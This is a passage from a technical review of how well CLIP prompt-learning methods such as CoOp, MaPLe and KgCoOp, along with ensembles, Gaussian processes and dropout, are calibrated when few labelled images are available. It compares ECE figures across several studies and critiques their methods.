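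| | Base classes: accuracy | Base classes: ECE | New classes: accuracy | New classes: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.5% | 3.58% | 74.3% | 4.43% |
| CoOp | 81.0% | 6.35% | 68.3% | 12.45% |
| MaPLe | 82.4% | 3.19% | 75.2% | 5.76% |
| KgCoOp | 81.2% | 6.02% | 73.7% | 3.71% |

(MaPLe's averages for the base classes leave out ImageNet.)

All three methods greatly improved accuracy on the base classes. On the new classes, CoOp was less accurate than zero-shot CLIP and had an ECE almost three times as high. If CoOp was overconfident in every bin on the new classes, its mean confidence there was about 81%, which would have matched its 81% accuracy on the base classes.

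CoOp's ECE varied widely between datasets. On base classes it ranged from 0.7% on a collection of common objects to 25.7% on aircraft models, and without the aircraft its average would be 4.4%. The problem was more widespread on new classes, where CoOp's ECE was higher than zero-shot CLIP's on ten of the 11 datasets.

Sharifdeen and colleagues describe the typical pattern as underconfidence on base classes and overconfidence on new ones. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) links the overconfidence specifically to CoOp and the underconfidence to KgCoOp. This second account fits the table better, since KgCoOp had a lower ECE than zero-shot CLIP on new classes.

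Ahamed and colleagues tested nine prompt methods on ten of the same datasets, again with 16 images per base class. That means only 80 training images for the five base classes of EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs. They used both CLIP and SigLIP, another image-text model, and averaged three seeds. The table shows the ECE:

| | Zero-shot | Average of nine prompt methods |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base classes | 3.79% | 4.54% |
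| CLIP, new classes | 4.65% | 5.98% |
| SigLIP, base classes | 4.64% | 2.75% |
| SigLIP, new classes | 3.22% | 4.31% |

Prompt learning doesn't always harm calibration. With SigLIP, it improved calibration on the base classes. With CLIP, the higher average ECE on new classes comes mainly from two methods, CoOp (12.63%) and ProDA (9.03%). Five of the nine methods had a lower ECE on those classes than zero-shot CLIP.

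Ahamed and colleagues varied the number of labelled images from 4 to 32 per class for three of the methods. With more images, ECE fell on base classes, as it does in networks trained from scratch, but rose on new classes. Collecting more labels for base classes may therefore make confidence on new classes less reliable.

Learning prompts may also be a poor way to adapt CLIP. Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2025), in *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, divided CIFAR-10 among 100 data holders that trained CLIP jointly without sharing images. ECE was 4.9% with learned prompts and 3.0% with AdaptFormer, which inserts small trainable layers into the frozen network. However, chance may explain part of this gap, because they computed ECE for each data holder and then averaged. If the 10,000 test images were split evenly, each value came from only 100 images,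 and chance alone adds a lot to ECE in a sample that small. It adds less for a more accurate model, and AdaptFormer was right 96.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the prompts.

### Correcting the confidence of learned prompts

Sharifdeen and colleagues compared several corrections, including DAC, which adjusts the temperature for new classes based on how far their text embeddings are from those of the base classes. Their own method adds two terms to the training loss. The margin term encourages a large and consistent gap between the true class's logit and the next largest, and the matching term keeps the mean and covariance of the text embeddings close to their zero-shot values.

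| ECE | CoOp, base → new | MaPLe, base → new | KgCoOp, base → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.35% → 12.45% | 3.19% → 5.76% | 6.02% → 3.71% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.96% → 9.45% | 2.89% → 7.28% | 8.79% → 5.18% |
| DAC (new classes only) | 7.00% | 4.61% | 4.47% |
| Margin and matching terms | 2.93% → 4.79% | 2.78% → 4.23% | 5.47% → 3.33% |

Temperature scaling slightly improved MaPLe's calibration on the base classes but worsened it on the new ones. This would happen if MaPLe were underconfident on the base classes and overconfident on the new ones, because a single temperature can't correct both.

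The other temperature results are harder to interpret. With temperature scaling, CoOp's accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.1% on base classes and from 35.2% to 42.0% on aircraft. A temperature can't change the accuracy of a trained model, so the results with and without scaling must come from different training runs, which may also explain some of the fall in ECE. For KgCoOp, temperature scaling made calibration worse even on the base classes, so the fitted temperature was evidently unsuitable.

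The two added loss terms lowered the ECE in all six cases, but the margin term may contribute little on new classes. In a test of MaPLe on ten datasets, the paper reports an average ECE of 5.09% with the margin term alone, but the ten values in its table average 6.15%, the same as MaPLe's average without the term. With both terms, the average was 4.48%.

Ahamed and colleagues got a similar result with two penalties on the text lists, one that pushes classes apart and one that holds each class near its zero-shot position. Their ECE for MaPLe was:

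| | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.29% | 6.18% |
| Pushing classes apart | 2.49% | 6.80% |
| Holding classes in place | 3.25% | 4.28% |
| Both | 2.80% | 4.08% |

The penalty that pushes classes apart helped only the base classes, while the one that holds them in place helped mainly the new ones, which supports the explanation based on angles. Averaged over all nine methods on CLIP, the two penalties together lowered ECE on new classes from 5.98% to 3.86%. Ahamed and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties using accuracy and ECE on three of the datasets, including their new classes. Someone with only a few labels for the base classes couldn't choose it this way.

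Even the corrected CoOp isn't an obvious choice for new classes. With the terms that Sharifdeen and colleagues added, it classified 69.3% of those images correctly with an ECE of 4.79%, while zero-shot CLIP reached 74.3% and 4.43% without further training. A user who knows whether an image belongs to a base or new class could use the learned prompt for base classes and the original prompt for new ones.

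### Does more pretraining improve calibration?

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. More pretraining data consistently improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, the ECE of a 50-layer network was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively.

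Labels are plentiful in ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with ten images per class. Pretraining should matter more with so few labels, because it makes a larger difference to the test error. But the result suggests that a larger pretraining collection won't fix calibration by itself. Minderer and colleagues found larger differences between types of network, with vision transformers better calibrated than ResNets of the same accuracy.

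Medical images differ more from the photographs used in pretraining. Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification*, trained three sizes of ResNet on 500, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 images, starting from either random or ImageNet-pretrained weights. They used retinal photographs with five grades of disease and images of tissue with or without cancer, and tested on 2,000 retinal and 2,000 tissue images.

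Pretraining clearly improved accuracy. On the retinal photographs it generally improved the Brier score too, but its effect on ECE was mixed, and networks trained from scratch were sometimes better calibrated. The two measures can differ because the Brier score also rewards better separation of the classes. Adding a second task to fine-tuning, recognising how far an image had been rotated, lowered the calibration error compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This task needs no extra labels, which makes it attractive for small datasets.

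Sambyal and colleagues also used a set of 317 chest X-rays and found no clear trend in calibration. The test set had only about 63 images. With 15 equally filled bins and 90% accuracy, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an expected ECE of about 12%, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

### Ensembles and Gaussian processes on frozen features

Training several last layers on the same frozen features takes much less compute than training a deep ensemble. *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* tested this on CIFAR-100 with five last layers that differed only in their random starting weights. On a 50-layer ResNet, each layer alone had an ECE between 8.0% and 8.4%, and the ensemble that averaged them had an ECE of 7.8%.

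The gain is small because training the last layer from different starting points leads to nearly the same result, unlike in a deep ensemble. With fixed features, cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights, there is only one best last layer.

A small trained layer that combined the five outputs lowered the ECE to 3.6%. The paper presents this as a method that doesn't use a calibration set, but it used the validation loss to choose which version of the layer to keep. The features also came from training on the full CIFAR-100, with up to 500 images per class, so the experiment doesn't test calibration with few labels.

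In *Bayesian Exploration of Pre-trained Models for Low-shot Image Classification*, Miao, Lei and colleagues (2024) used 1 to 16 labelled images per class. They built a Gaussian process on frozen features from CLIP and two other pretrained networks. The Gaussian process starts from the zero-shot prediction and adjusts it according to the labels of similar training images.

A Gaussian process also gives a variance, which behaves as epistemic uncertainty should. With one training image, a noise variance of 0.01 and a similarity $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the variance for a new image is

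$$1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1.01}$$

It is 0.20 for a new image with a similarity of 0.9 and 0.99 for one with a similarity of 0.1. More training images can only reduce it, as long as the settings stay the same.

On ImageNet, Miao and colleagues reported an ECE of 7.9%, slightly worse than one of the ensembles they compared. But they used the largest predicted mean as the confidence, without the variance, so this figure doesn't show whether the variance is useful. They tested the variance on a different task, telling sketches from ordinary photographs. Its AUROC was 0.85, against 0.82 for the confidence of averaged last layers.

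The averaged last layers were underconfident, whereas the single last layers in Morales-Álvarez and colleagues' experiments were overconfident. Averaging three networks with different features could explain this, although the training also differed.

### Monte Carlo dropout and logit noise: no direct test

None of these studies tests Monte Carlo dropout or a logit-noise model on pretrained features with few labels. Sharma came closest, working with brain scans and training only the new classification layers and either the last two blocks of a vision transformer or the last stage of a ResNet. Dropout didn't lower the ECE, but there were about 1,250 training images per class, so labels were not scarce.

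Adding dropout to a frozen network takes little work. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) describes versions that place it directly after the pretrained part or just before the output layer. Every forward pass would use the same pretrained features, so the spread in predictions between passes would not reflect any uncertainty about whether those features suit the new images.

With ten classes, a logit-noise model would double the last layer's weights from 5,120 to 10,240, and it would have to learn them from perhaps 100 images. A penalty like CLAP's could stop the layer from fitting every label, leaving some errors for the model to learn the noise from.

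Testing both methods would take little computation, since every last layer could use the same stored features. The test should include zero-shot CLIP with a fitted temperature as another baseline. Zero-shot CLIP needs no training images, so a clinic could use all 200 of its labelled scans to fit the temperature, if CLIP recognises the diseases well enough to be useful.
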